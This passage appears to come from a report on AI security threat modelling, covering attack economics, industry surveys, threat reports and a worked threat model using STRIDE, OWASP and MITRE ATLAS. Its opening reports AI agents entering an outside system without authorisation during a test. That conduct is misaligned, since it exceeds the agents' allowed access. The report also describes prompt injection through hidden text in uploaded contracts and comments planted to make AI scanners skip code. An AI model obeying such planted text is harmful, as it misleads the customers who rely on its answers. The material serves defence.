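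The table leaves out AI agents that enter outside systems without authorisation, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. Those agents were working on a test and no person wanted the break-in, so a category based on human motives doesn't describe them well.

### When an attack pays

An attack pays when the chance of success times the value gained exceeds the cost plus the expected penalty:

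p × V > C + F

Here p is the chance of success, V is the value of success, and C is what the attacker spends on the attempt whether or not it works. F is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss the attacker would then suffer.

Suppose a developer wants to benefit from a rival's stronger model. It could buy access openly and offer the model inside one of its own products, as the rival's terms allow. It could instead distil the model through proxy networks or hire people to steal the weights. The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars.

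| Option | Chance of success | Value if it works | Expected value | Cost | Expected penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying access | 100% | 15 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Distilling through proxies | 50% | 100 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Stealing the weights | 5% | 500 | 25 | 10 | 150 | −135 |

For distillation, assume the developer collects 20 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each. At $10 per million tokens, these cost $400,000. The developer spreads them across 5,380 accounts, the number Anthropic says Moonshot used over ten days. At $100 each, the accounts cost another $538,000. Engineers and computing bring the total to $10 million. The developer also faces a one-in-five chance of sanctions or a lawsuit that costs $50 million, so the expected penalty is $10 million.

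The cost of stealing the weights is the largest budget that RAND's attacker classes allow for one operation by a leading state-backed group. The expected penalty assumes a 30 per cent chance that the company loses $500 million because prosecutors charge its executives and its customers leave.

On these assumptions, distillation is the developer's best choice. The weights would be worth five times as much as a distilled model, but the chance of getting them is too small to justify the likely penalty.

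An intelligence service might choose differently because it has little to fear from foreign courts. Without the penalties, its expected gain is $40 million from distillation and $15 million from theft. If the service's better hackers raise the chance of theft succeeding from 5 to 15 per cent, the expected gain from theft rises to $65 million, making it the best choice.

The example also suggests that closing accounts early is a better defence than making them more expensive. Mitchell reports that average underground prices for AI-related credentials more than doubled in 2026. If the price of accounts doubled in the example, the distiller would pay only another $538,000. Closing accounts early enough to halve the chance of success would cut the gain from $30 million to $5 million, and the developer would then do better to buy access.

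That comparison assumes the rival is willing to sell. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese developer can't choose the first option. For that developer, distillation only has to be better than doing nothing, which with these figures requires a chance of success above 20 per cent.

The rule works best for attackers who care mainly about money and can judge their chances. Protesters may be willing to lose money, and some thieves overestimate their chances of getting away with it.

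### What practitioners report

Academic researchers have often studied attacks that use gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would shift a model's output. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and industry, argued that actual attackers use simpler methods. One of its three case studies examined phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector. The pages' makers had used tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo.

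*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't identify any attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same finding and explains why it makes sense for network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders usually can't query the model and can't see its gradients, so the most practical attack is to alter the traffic without knowing anything about the model.

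This evidence has a weakness, because an attacker would compute gradients on a private computer and the victim would see only the resulting input. But attackers have little reason to compute gradients while simple tricks succeed. Mitchell describes a recent attack on machine-learning detectors that apparently took no mathematics. TeamPCP put text in the comments of its malicious code to make AI security scanners fail or skip the code.

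#### The Microsoft interviews

A Microsoft team interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020). Twenty-two of the organisations were in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government. All 28 thought securing AI systems was important, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was more worried about targeted phishing and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

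The paper gives two different figures for how many organisations lacked the right tools, 25 out of 28 in one place and 22 out of 25 in another, though both are close to nine in ten.

The interviewers also asked which attack would affect each organisation most. Poisoning got ten votes and model theft six. Nobody chose an attack through the machine-learning supply chain or through software dependencies. (The votes add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations was supposed to choose only one.)

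Since then, attackers have repeatedly compromised software that AI developers depend on, whereas poisoned training data has few confirmed victims outside the laboratory. The answers suggest that organisations were paying little attention to attacks on this software, but they weren't predictions, because the question was about damage rather than likelihood. The sample was also small, included no start-ups and came mostly from the United States and Europe.

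#### Larger surveys and recent incidents

A later, larger study, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), surveyed 139 practitioners. It found no characteristic of an organisation that predicted whether it would be attacked, but organisations that had been attacked or expected to be had more defences. The paper also cites 15 earlier interviews that provided evidence of rudimentary attacks on AI systems in use.

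*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about how they used AI and compared their answers with researchers' assumptions about six widely studied attacks. All six were possible in some real settings, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than companies usually give outsiders.

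Grosse and colleagues collected 32 AI security incidents for *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024) and found that many resulted from neglecting established security and privacy practices. The collection can show how incidents happen, but it is too small to show how common they are.

Companies may also miss attacks because they aren't looking for them. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a study of 72 people which concluded that machine-learning practitioners had little awareness of security and privacy threats because they prioritized making their systems work.

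Reports from 2025 and 2026 show that one attack known from research, model extraction, has become routine. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated it on small models in 2016. In September 2026 Google said that coordinated distillation campaigns against its models happened regularly and that some involved more than 100 million prompts, according to Mitchell. The campaign Google described in February had involved about 100,000. Hultquist (2026), chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that these attacks were concentrated on leading laboratories but would probably spread to other companies as they opened their models to customers.

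In other respects, recent reports support Apruzzese and colleagues. Distillers mostly ask a model ordinary questions. Google's May report says attackers had not found a way past the core security of leading models and were targeting the software around them instead. In November, Hultquist said intruders were mostly still exploiting "known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

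### Google's finding on state groups

In its February report, Google said that during 2025 it "did not observe any direct attacks on frontier models" from the groups it tracks. These include propaganda operations and advanced persistent threats (APTs), skilled, usually state-backed groups that may stay in a victim's network for a long time.

Google worded the finding differently elsewhere. The report's summary extends it to generative AI products but mentions only APTs and gives no dates. Google's short announcement, *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI*, refers to "the last few months" rather than all of 2025. The version that gives a year is the easiest to check against later reports.

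That version is narrower than it may sound:

- It covers only what Google observed. The May report drew on Google's own research, activity on Gemini and investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Google might learn of an attack on another developer only if that developer hired Mandiant or shared what it knew.
- It covers only groups that Google was tracking. A new group, or one that Google had mistaken for ordinary criminals, might not count.
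- "Direct attacks" evidently excludes the use of Gemini to prepare attacks on others, since the same report describes groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia doing this.
- "Frontier models" excludes AI research at universities and hospitals, and the tools that programmers connect to a model.

Google also attributed the extraction attempts it saw to private companies and researchers. That doesn't rule out government encouragement, which would be hard to detect from request records alone.

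In June 2026 Google said that a Chinese-linked group, UNC6508, had secretly taken data from American and Canadian research institutions for more than a year. The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026) dates the group's activity to between 2023 and 2025 and reports that it also sought information on defence and military strategy. In September Google added that the group had specifically targeted proprietary AI research, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

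This doesn't contradict the February finding, because Google didn't say that the group had attacked a frontier model. But it means that at least one state-linked group was probably stealing AI research during the period the finding covers. The case also shows that intrusions can take a long time to discover, so a report published six weeks after the end of 2025 could easily have missed some of that year's attacks.

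State-linked groups have since come closer to attacking AI systems themselves. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* quotes Google's September report that UNC6508 was researching vulnerabilities in AI models. The group had also run an open model on its victims' cloud accounts, which let it use their computing power without leaving the records that a commercial model would. In November Google reported that a suspected North Korean group had altered the settings of Claude Code during attacks on cryptocurrency companies. When a victim started the tool, it downloaded a program that gave the attackers access. The attacks targeted the companies using the tool and did not involve Claude's weights.

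The February finding therefore still accurately describes what Google had seen. But it is weak evidence that states weren't interested in AI developers, and even weaker evidence that none had broken into one, because Google's reports can't include attacks that nobody has found.

### Biases in the record

Much of the public record of attacks comes from the companies that experienced them, which choose what to publish. Google, for example, reported that its systems recognised the 100,000-prompt campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces. A company has less reason to publicise an attack that worked, and it can't report one that it never noticed. American developers also have a political interest in describing Chinese distillation, since they want the government's help against it.

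Companies' choices about what to report can also distort the picture of who the attackers are. Anthropic's September report lists seven Chinese distillers and no others, whereas Google says that extraction attempts against its models came from companies and researchers around the world. Chinese developers may account for most of the activity, but they also have to use false accounts to access Claude, and a network of false accounts is easier to notice than an American company distilling Claude through an account in its own name.

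Careless attackers are easier to catch, so they are overrepresented in the record. If defenders detect eight of ten careless groups but only one of ten careful ones, nearly 90 per cent of the groups on record will be careless, when the true share is half. Google acknowledges that it disrupted some state-backed groups' campaigns because of their "operational security failures", meaning mistakes in hiding what they were doing, and it has much less to report about groups that made no such mistakes.

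Many of the companies that publish threat reports also sell protection, so they benefit when customers are worried. On the day Google released its November report, its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promoted a product called AI Threat Defense alongside it. This doesn't make these companies' findings false, and Google's statement that it saw no direct attacks by state groups is unlikely to worry customers. But Google also sells Gemini, so it benefits when people think that leading models are hard to attack.

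The identity of the attacker is the hardest thing for outsiders to check. Companies rarely publish the payment details, internet addresses and request records that they use to link accounts to a government or a rival. Their secrecy is partly justified, because publishing the records would expose customers' private information and show attackers which mistakes to avoid. Readers can be more confident in a case like Ding's, where prosecutors had to show their evidence to a jury and a judge later rejected part of their argument.

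Public databases depend less on vendors but have their own gaps. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) drew on 1,130 entries submitted to the AI Incident Database by journalists, users and researchers, and linked 320 of them to 47 AI companies. Anyone can submit a screenshot of a chatbot's offensive answer, but the use of a stolen API key may leave no trace except an unusually large bill, which the customer doesn't have to show anyone.

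## Building a threat model for an AI product

A company can't defend equally well against every attacker, so it has to decide which attacks matter most to its product. A threat model is a written account of what a system must protect, who might attack it, which routes they could take, and what the company does about each one.

Suppose a small firm sells a document assistant. Customers upload contracts and reports, then ask questions about them through the firm's API. The firm has fine-tuned a model on its own examples and runs it on a cloud platform that also sells access to other companies' models.

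### Drawing the system and tracing the routes

According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a team should reserve at least two hours for a threat-modelling meeting. The team usually spends the first hour agreeing on how the system works and the second finding threats and responses. The meeting should include engineers, testers, security staff and product owners who can weigh risks against business goals. If two hours isn't enough, the team should divide the system into parts and model each separately.

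The firm's team begins by drawing how data moves through the product:

1. A customer uploads files, and a program extracts the text and adds it to a search index.
2. One of the customer's employees sends a question with the customer's API key.
3. The application finds relevant passages in that customer's files and combines them with the question and the system prompt.
4. It sends all of this to the model, using the firm's own cloud key.
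5. It returns the answer and records the exchange for billing.

The team also diagrams how the firm makes the product. Engineers fine-tune the model on a set of examples, and an automated build system downloads open-source packages. Teams can easily forget this process because customers never see it.

Next the team lists its assets, the things worth protecting. Microsoft advises starting with these rather than with attacks. The firm's assets include its customers' files and API keys, its own cloud key, the fine-tuned weights and their training examples. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* adds less traditional assets, such as users' trust and the correctness of answers. For this product, a wrong answer about a contract deadline could harm a customer more than a day without the service would. The billing records are also an asset because they contain customers' text, so the detail that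 helps the firm catch an intruder also increases what the intruder could steal.

The team then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data arrives from someone it trusts less. The API is an obvious one. Uploaded files are easier to miss because the customer who uploads a contract has an account, but a stranger may have written it. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) advises Microsoft's product teams to assume that attackers have compromised both their training data and its supplier. The firm can sensibly assume the same of uploaded files and downloaded packages.

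The team also has to choose which attackers to plan for. It picks criminal resellers, a rival developer, dishonest business partners of its customers, and thieves who tamper with open-source packages. It leaves out the most capable intelligence services because it couldn't afford to stop one, and it writes that decision down so that a manager or a large customer can object.

Finally, the team traces each attacker's route to an asset. The cloud key could leak if an engineer left it in a sample program the firm published. A reseller's software would find the key, test which models the key can access and add it to a pool. The key is valuable to the reseller, who has no interest in contracts, because it works for everything the platform sells, including models far more expensive than the firm's own.

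A rival developer needs only a customer account to try to copy the model. It could upload a few hundred public reports, ask thousands of questions about them and train its own model on the answers. It would never see another customer's files, but its model might gain much of the skill that the firm paid to develop.

A dishonest supplier can attack the application without an account. For example, it could send one of the firm's customers a contract containing a hidden instruction to describe the penalty clause as standard. If the customer uploads the contract and an employee later asks about penalties, the application passes the hidden instruction to the model along with the real clause.

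Attackers can target the build system through the software packages it downloads. The firm uses an open-source package to extract text from PDFs. If attackers publish an altered version, the build system might download it overnight, and the altered code would then run on a server that holds both the uploaded files and the cloud key. The attackers could steal the key even if no engineer had ever published it.

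### What STRIDE, NIST and OWASP add

The team can now use published frameworks to look for routes it has missed. Microsoft's STRIDE framework has six categories of threat, and the team checks each part of its diagram against them.

| Category | Meaning | Example in the document assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A thief asks questions with a customer's key |
| Tampering | Changing data or code | Someone alters the PDF package |
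| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A customer disputes the requests on its bill |
| Information disclosure | Revealing something to the wrong person | An answer quotes another customer's contract |
| Denial of service | Making the service unavailable | Enormous uploads use up the firm's capacity |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one shouldn't have | A stranger's document controls what the model does |

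This exercise turns up four problems that the team's routes don't include: the theft of a customer's key, the disputed bill, the leak between customers and the enormous uploads. But the rival's copying is hard to classify. The nearest category is information disclosure, yet the firm intended to give the rival each answer. The harm comes from collecting thousands of them, so a team that examines one exchange at a time won't see it.

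Software can also produce a list of threats from the diagram. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* describes using Microsoft's tool, which identified 96 threats. The post praises the tool for raising issues that people might not think of, but calls the threats repetitive and the list "a bit of an overload".

Marshall and colleagues extend Microsoft's method to machine learning by comparing each attack with a familiar one and rating its severity. For example, they compare targeted data poisoning to an intruder who keeps a foothold on a network, and rate it critical. They compare poisoning that only ruins a model's quality to a denial of service, and rate it important. The comparisons are meant to help security engineers and data scientists talk to each other, since few people are trained in both fields.

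The ratings are less useful to the firm because they don't depend on the product. Marshall and colleagues called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning in 2019. But the firm writes its own fine-tuning examples, so it probably has less to fear from poisoned training data than a company that trains on its users' messages. It may get more from their review questions. One is whether an outsider could put a new interface on the model and resell it, which is roughly what proxy networks now do. Another is whether the team could trace a bad record to where it entered the data.

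NIST's taxonomy, which Vassilev and colleagues intend as a common language for other standards to build on, helps the team describe attacks precisely. If an engineer reports that someone has "poisoned the assistant", colleagues might assume the firm needs to retrain its model. Under the taxonomy, the supplier's contract is an indirect prompt injection. It didn't alter the training data, so retraining on clean examples wouldn't remove it, but deleting the file would. The taxonomy is less useful for the leaked cloud key, which is an ordinary attack on the platform around the model.

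The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a shorter guide that ranks the ten most serious risks to applications that use language models. OWASP (2026) says hundreds of AI security experts developed the latest edition. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a company that sells security software, explains that practitioners' votes count for three-quarters of the ranking and a collection of 7,714 incidents, which OWASP used for the first time, counts for the rest. Prompt injection is first, as in the previous edition. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than it needs, has risen from sixth to third.

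Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had used only the incident data. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which companies work so hard to stop prompt injection that few successful attacks reach the databases. That may be part of it, but the choice of databases could matter just as much. The incidents came from public records of software vulnerabilities, which mostly describe flaws that a maker can identify and fix. An instruction hidden in one supplier's contract would probably never get an entry. The records were also incomplete, and 1,075 of them had too little detail to classify.

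The firm can use the list to quickly check its coverage. The supplier's contract falls under prompt injection, the altered package under supply chain (fourth on the list), and the leaked key under unbounded consumption (sixth), which covers costs that attackers run up with stolen credentials. But none of the ten headings mentions copying a model, so a team that used only the headings could overlook the rival.

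### What an ATLAS entry contains

MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems is much more detailed. The July 2026 release of its data file, MITRE ATLAS (2026), contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques (more specific versions of techniques), up from 15, 66 and 46 in September 2025. The entry below, with its description paraphrased, fits the leaked key.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
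| Identifier | AML.T0012 |
| Name | Valid Accounts |
| Description | Attackers obtain credentials for existing accounts and use them to get in. These may be a person's username and password, or API keys for AI services. The credentials may lead to further AI files, such as models and data. They may also bring extra privileges, such as permission to change those files during development or in a live product. |
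| Tactics | Initial Access, Privilege Escalation |
| Platform | Enterprise |
| Maturity | Realized |
| Equivalent in ATT&CK | T1078 |
| References | None |
| Created | 24 January 2022 |
| Last modified | 27 May 2026 |

The maturity field in MITRE ATLAS describes how strong the evidence for a technique is. "Feasible" means that researchers have made it work, "demonstrated" means that someone has shown it against a realistic system, and "realized" means that attackers have used it. The ratings aren't always consistent. ATLAS rates distillation, which is training a copy of a model on its answers, as only demonstrated. But it rates the use of proxy services as realized, and that entry cites Anthropic's account of rivals distilling Claude.

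The entry refers to the matching technique in ATT&CK, but it doesn't cover how often thieves use stolen keys or what a theft would cost. The firm will need the ATT&CK catalogue as well, since most of its servers and staff accounts are ordinary ones. By October 2026, MITRE had listed 227 techniques in the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks and cloud systems.

ATLAS also contains case studies that describe particular attacks step by step. Some draw on published reports, and users can submit others. For instance, the entry on proxy services links to a case study of LLMjacking and cites Sysdig's original article. Cunningham (2026) describes a MITRE project with industry partners that added more case studies and a rapid-response process. MITRE had 33 case studies in September 2025. EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff, gives a total of 57, apparently from a release shortly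 before July's.

ATLAS can include a case only if somebody notices the attack and is willing to describe it, so it has some of the same gaps as other public records. Researchers who demonstrate an attack usually want to publish it, so their work is more likely to appear than a theft carried out in secret. The firm therefore shouldn't use the number of case studies to estimate how common an attack is.

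### Ranking the risks

To decide what to fix first, the team estimates what each risk would cost in an average year. For the leaked key, it multiplies the chance of a leak by the loss per day and the number of days before someone notices. It assumes a 10 per cent chance of a leak in any year and a loss of $46,000 a day, Brucato's worst case for a stolen cloud account. If the firm finds the theft after five days:

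0.10 × $46,000 × 5 = $23,000

If it finds the theft after six hours, a quarter of a day:

0.10 × $46,000 × 0.25 = $1,150

The $23,000 is an annual average, since the firm would lose nothing in nine years out of ten and $230,000 in the other. This average is useful for comparing risks and judging how much to spend on each.

The table compares the four routes. All the figures except the $46,000 are invented. The low column combines the most favourable assumptions that the team thinks plausible, and the high column combines the least favourable.

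| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked key, found after five days | 10% | $230,000 | $23,000 | $750 | $69,000 |
| Altered package | 2% | $800,000 | $16,000 | $1,000 | $240,000 |
| Poisoned contract | 5% | $200,000 | $10,000 | $500 | $150,000 |
| Rival copying the model | 3% | $200,000 | $6,000 | $500 | $50,000 |

The leaked key ranks first on the team's best guesses, but the altered package ranks first in both the low and the high columns. The key leads the best guesses only because the team used a worst case for its daily loss and ordinary estimates for everything else. If a thief would spend $5,000 a day, the key's expected loss falls to $2,500 and it drops to last place. Even at $46,000 a day, the key ranks below the package if the firm can find the theft within about three and a half days.

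The ranges overlap so much that the order of the risks means little. Critics of this kind of ranking say the probabilities are guesses, and here they are right. The calculation is more useful for comparing controls than for ordering risks. An alert that cuts the time to discovery from five days to six hours removes 95 per cent of the expected loss, regardless of the chance of a leak or how much the thief spends each day.

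The team still needs the uncertain figures to decide whether to buy the alert, but it can work out how accurate they have to be. Suppose the alert costs $2,000 a year, including staff time. At $46,000 a day, it pays for itself if the yearly chance of a leak is above 0.9 per cent. At $5,000 a day, the chance must be above 8.4 per cent. If everyone on the team thinks the chance is higher than that, they can buy the alert without agreeing on an exact figure.

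Expected losses also don't distinguish a setback from a disaster. The high estimate for the altered package is an 8 per cent chance of losing $3 million, which could close a small firm. Its owners might reasonably spend more than the expected loss to avoid that. The rows aren't independent either, because an altered package is one way for the key to leak. If the team counted that possibility in both rows, it has counted some of the loss twice.

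### Choosing controls and recording what remains

For each route, the team chooses a control that makes the attack harder or less harmful, and a warning sign that would reveal an attempt. Mapping the routes to MITRE ATLAS helps because it links techniques to possible mitigations. For example, it lists resource budgets for attacks that run up a victim's costs, and authentication, rate limits and monitoring for model extraction.

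| Route | Steps in ATLAS | Main control | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked key | Valid accounts (AML.T0012), then running up costs (AML.T0034) | Restrict the key to the firm's own model and cap daily spending | A request for any other model |
| Rival copying the model | New accounts (AML.T0021), then extraction through the API (AML.T0024.002) | Verify the identity of heavy users | The same files in several accounts that look unrelated |
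| Poisoned contract | Planting text in searched files (AML.T0070), then indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Give the model no power to act, and show users the passage behind each answer | Text in a file that a reader can't see on the page |
| Altered package | Compromised AI software (AML.T0010.001), then a malicious package (AML.T0011.001) | Fix package versions, and extract text on a machine with no keys or internet access | An attempt by that machine to contact an outside address |

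A good warning sign is something that rarely happens in legitimate use. The firm's application calls only one model, so a request for another almost certainly comes from a thief or an engineer's mistake. Hidden text is a weaker sign of a poisoned contract, because many scanned PDFs have an invisible layer of text that makes them searchable. The firm would have to compare that layer with the visible page instead of flagging every file that has one.

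The rival is the hardest attacker to detect. Matching files don't reliably reveal which accounts belong to it, because unrelated customers often upload the same public regulation or standard contract, and a careful rival could give each of its accounts different files. The firm can at least find matches by comparing the files' hashes, without having staff read customers' documents.

A spending cap could reduce the loss from a leaked key more than the alert does. With a cap of $1,000 a day, a thief who went unnoticed for five days would cost the firm $5,000, and the expected yearly loss would be $500. The firm would have to set the cap above its normal spending and keep the alert, since a cap alone can take the product offline.

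Other controls have drawbacks that don't appear in the table. Microsoft warns that they add complexity, slow the product down and create work for the people who review logs and approve actions. If the firm extracts text on an isolated machine, for instance, its engineers have to maintain that machine and customers may wait longer for their uploads.

The last step is to record the risks that remain after the controls are in place. For the leaked key, the team might record that a thief can still spend up to the daily cap, that the finance director has accepted this risk, and that the team will review it if the firm changes cloud platform. The team also records the decision to ignore intelligence services. If the firm later wins a defence ministry as a customer, it should reconsider that decision before accepting any files.

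### Testing the model

A firm can check many of the assumptions in its threat model, for example through a red-team exercise, in which people attack the firm's system with its permission. MITRE ATLAS describes exercises for all four attack routes. A team can run up costs within a set limit, simulate extraction, plant misleading files in the collection that the application searches, or introduce an untrusted package to see whether the build system rejects it.

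An exercise can replace a guess in the ranking with a measurement. For example, the red team could use the cloud key from an unfamiliar address, request a model that the firm never uses, and time how long somebody takes to react. If the alert goes off at once but nobody reads it for 30 hours, the expected yearly loss is $5,750 instead of $1,150.

Passing a test proves less than failing one. Suppose the red team plants 20 poisoned contracts and the assistant handles all of them correctly. Even if those contracts were a random sample of what attackers might send, attacks could succeed as much as 14 per cent of the time, at the 95 per cent confidence level. They won't be a random sample, either, because a real attacker can keep changing a document until it works.

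Checking a threat model against other companies' incidents is a cheaper test. Marshall and colleagues recommend collecting news stories about attacks on similar products and asking what the same attacks would do to one's own. When attackers altered the LiteLLM package in March 2026, the firm could have checked whether its threat model included a route from a downloaded package to the cloud key. If that route was missing, the diagram was incomplete, even if the firm didn't use LiteLLM.

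This only works if victims share enough detail about an attack for others to recognise it. A small firm may worry that customers will leave if it admits to a breach. It could still report the technical details through an industry group without publishing its name, or submit a case study to ATLAS.

### Do the frameworks help?

A common objection is that catalogues encourage box-ticking. A team could write a sentence about each of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS and change nothing in the product. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, has found, however, that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or treat security as a checkbox exercise, and it recommends ATLAS as a remedy.

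Both can happen, and which one does probably depends on the order of work. A team that starts from its own diagram can then use a catalogue to find gaps, as the firm did when STRIDE led it to consider the disputed bill, while a team that starts from the catalogue may spend its two hours on techniques that don't apply to its product. Microsoft suggests measuring success by whether a team pairs the risks it finds with clear mitigations, instead of just documenting them. The firm could apply that test by listing what its engineers changed after the meeting, and an empty list would mean the meeting was box-ticking.

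Another objection is that frameworks lag behind products, especially those in which a model acts through tools. The dates in ATLAS support this. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol for connecting models to other software in November 2024, but MITRE's ATLAS entry on compromised agent tools in the supply chain dates from March 2026. So does its entry on proxy services, although Sysdig described the resale of stolen model access in 2024. OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025, and Invicti reports that the 2026 list treats neither list as complete without the other.

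The firm doesn't have to wait for a new entry, because its diagram will change as soon as the product does. Suppose it lets the assistant send e-mail. A hidden instruction in a supplier's contract could then make the model send a customer's other files to the supplier, where previously it could only produce a misleading answer. If that raises the loss from $200,000 to $2 million, the expected yearly loss rises from $10,000 to $100,000, well above the best guess for any other risk in the table. The firm could require a person to approve each message, as Microsoft recommends for high-risk actions. It should redo this part of the threat model before releasing the feature.

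A smaller problem with frequent updates is that two teams may refer to different versions of the same framework. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) suggested naming and numbering such guides so that people could discuss them more precisely. The 2026 OWASP list now specifies which versions of nine other frameworks it refers to. The firm should likewise note which release of ATLAS it used.

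There is little evidence on whether threat modelling helps teams find more flaws in AI products. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) notes that research on AI threats had produced few methods shown to work in practice. It introduces ThreatFinderAI, a tool that guides a team through the assets, threats and countermeasures. In the evaluation, participants used the tool to try to recreate a threat model that security experts had made for a healthcare platform. This test measures how closely people using the tool can match experts, but not whether they would find flaws the experts had missed or whether the finished product would be safer.

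The evidence from ordinary security is somewhat better. Researchers taught threat modelling to 25 staff at New York City's cyber defence agency and reported the results in 2018. After 120 days, measures the staff designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented attackers from taking over five privileged accounts, and led to the repair of three vulnerable public servers. But the study had no comparison group, so some of this might have happened anyway. A stronger test would give the same AI product to two groups of similar engineers, teach threat modelling to only one group, and count the real flaws each group found.
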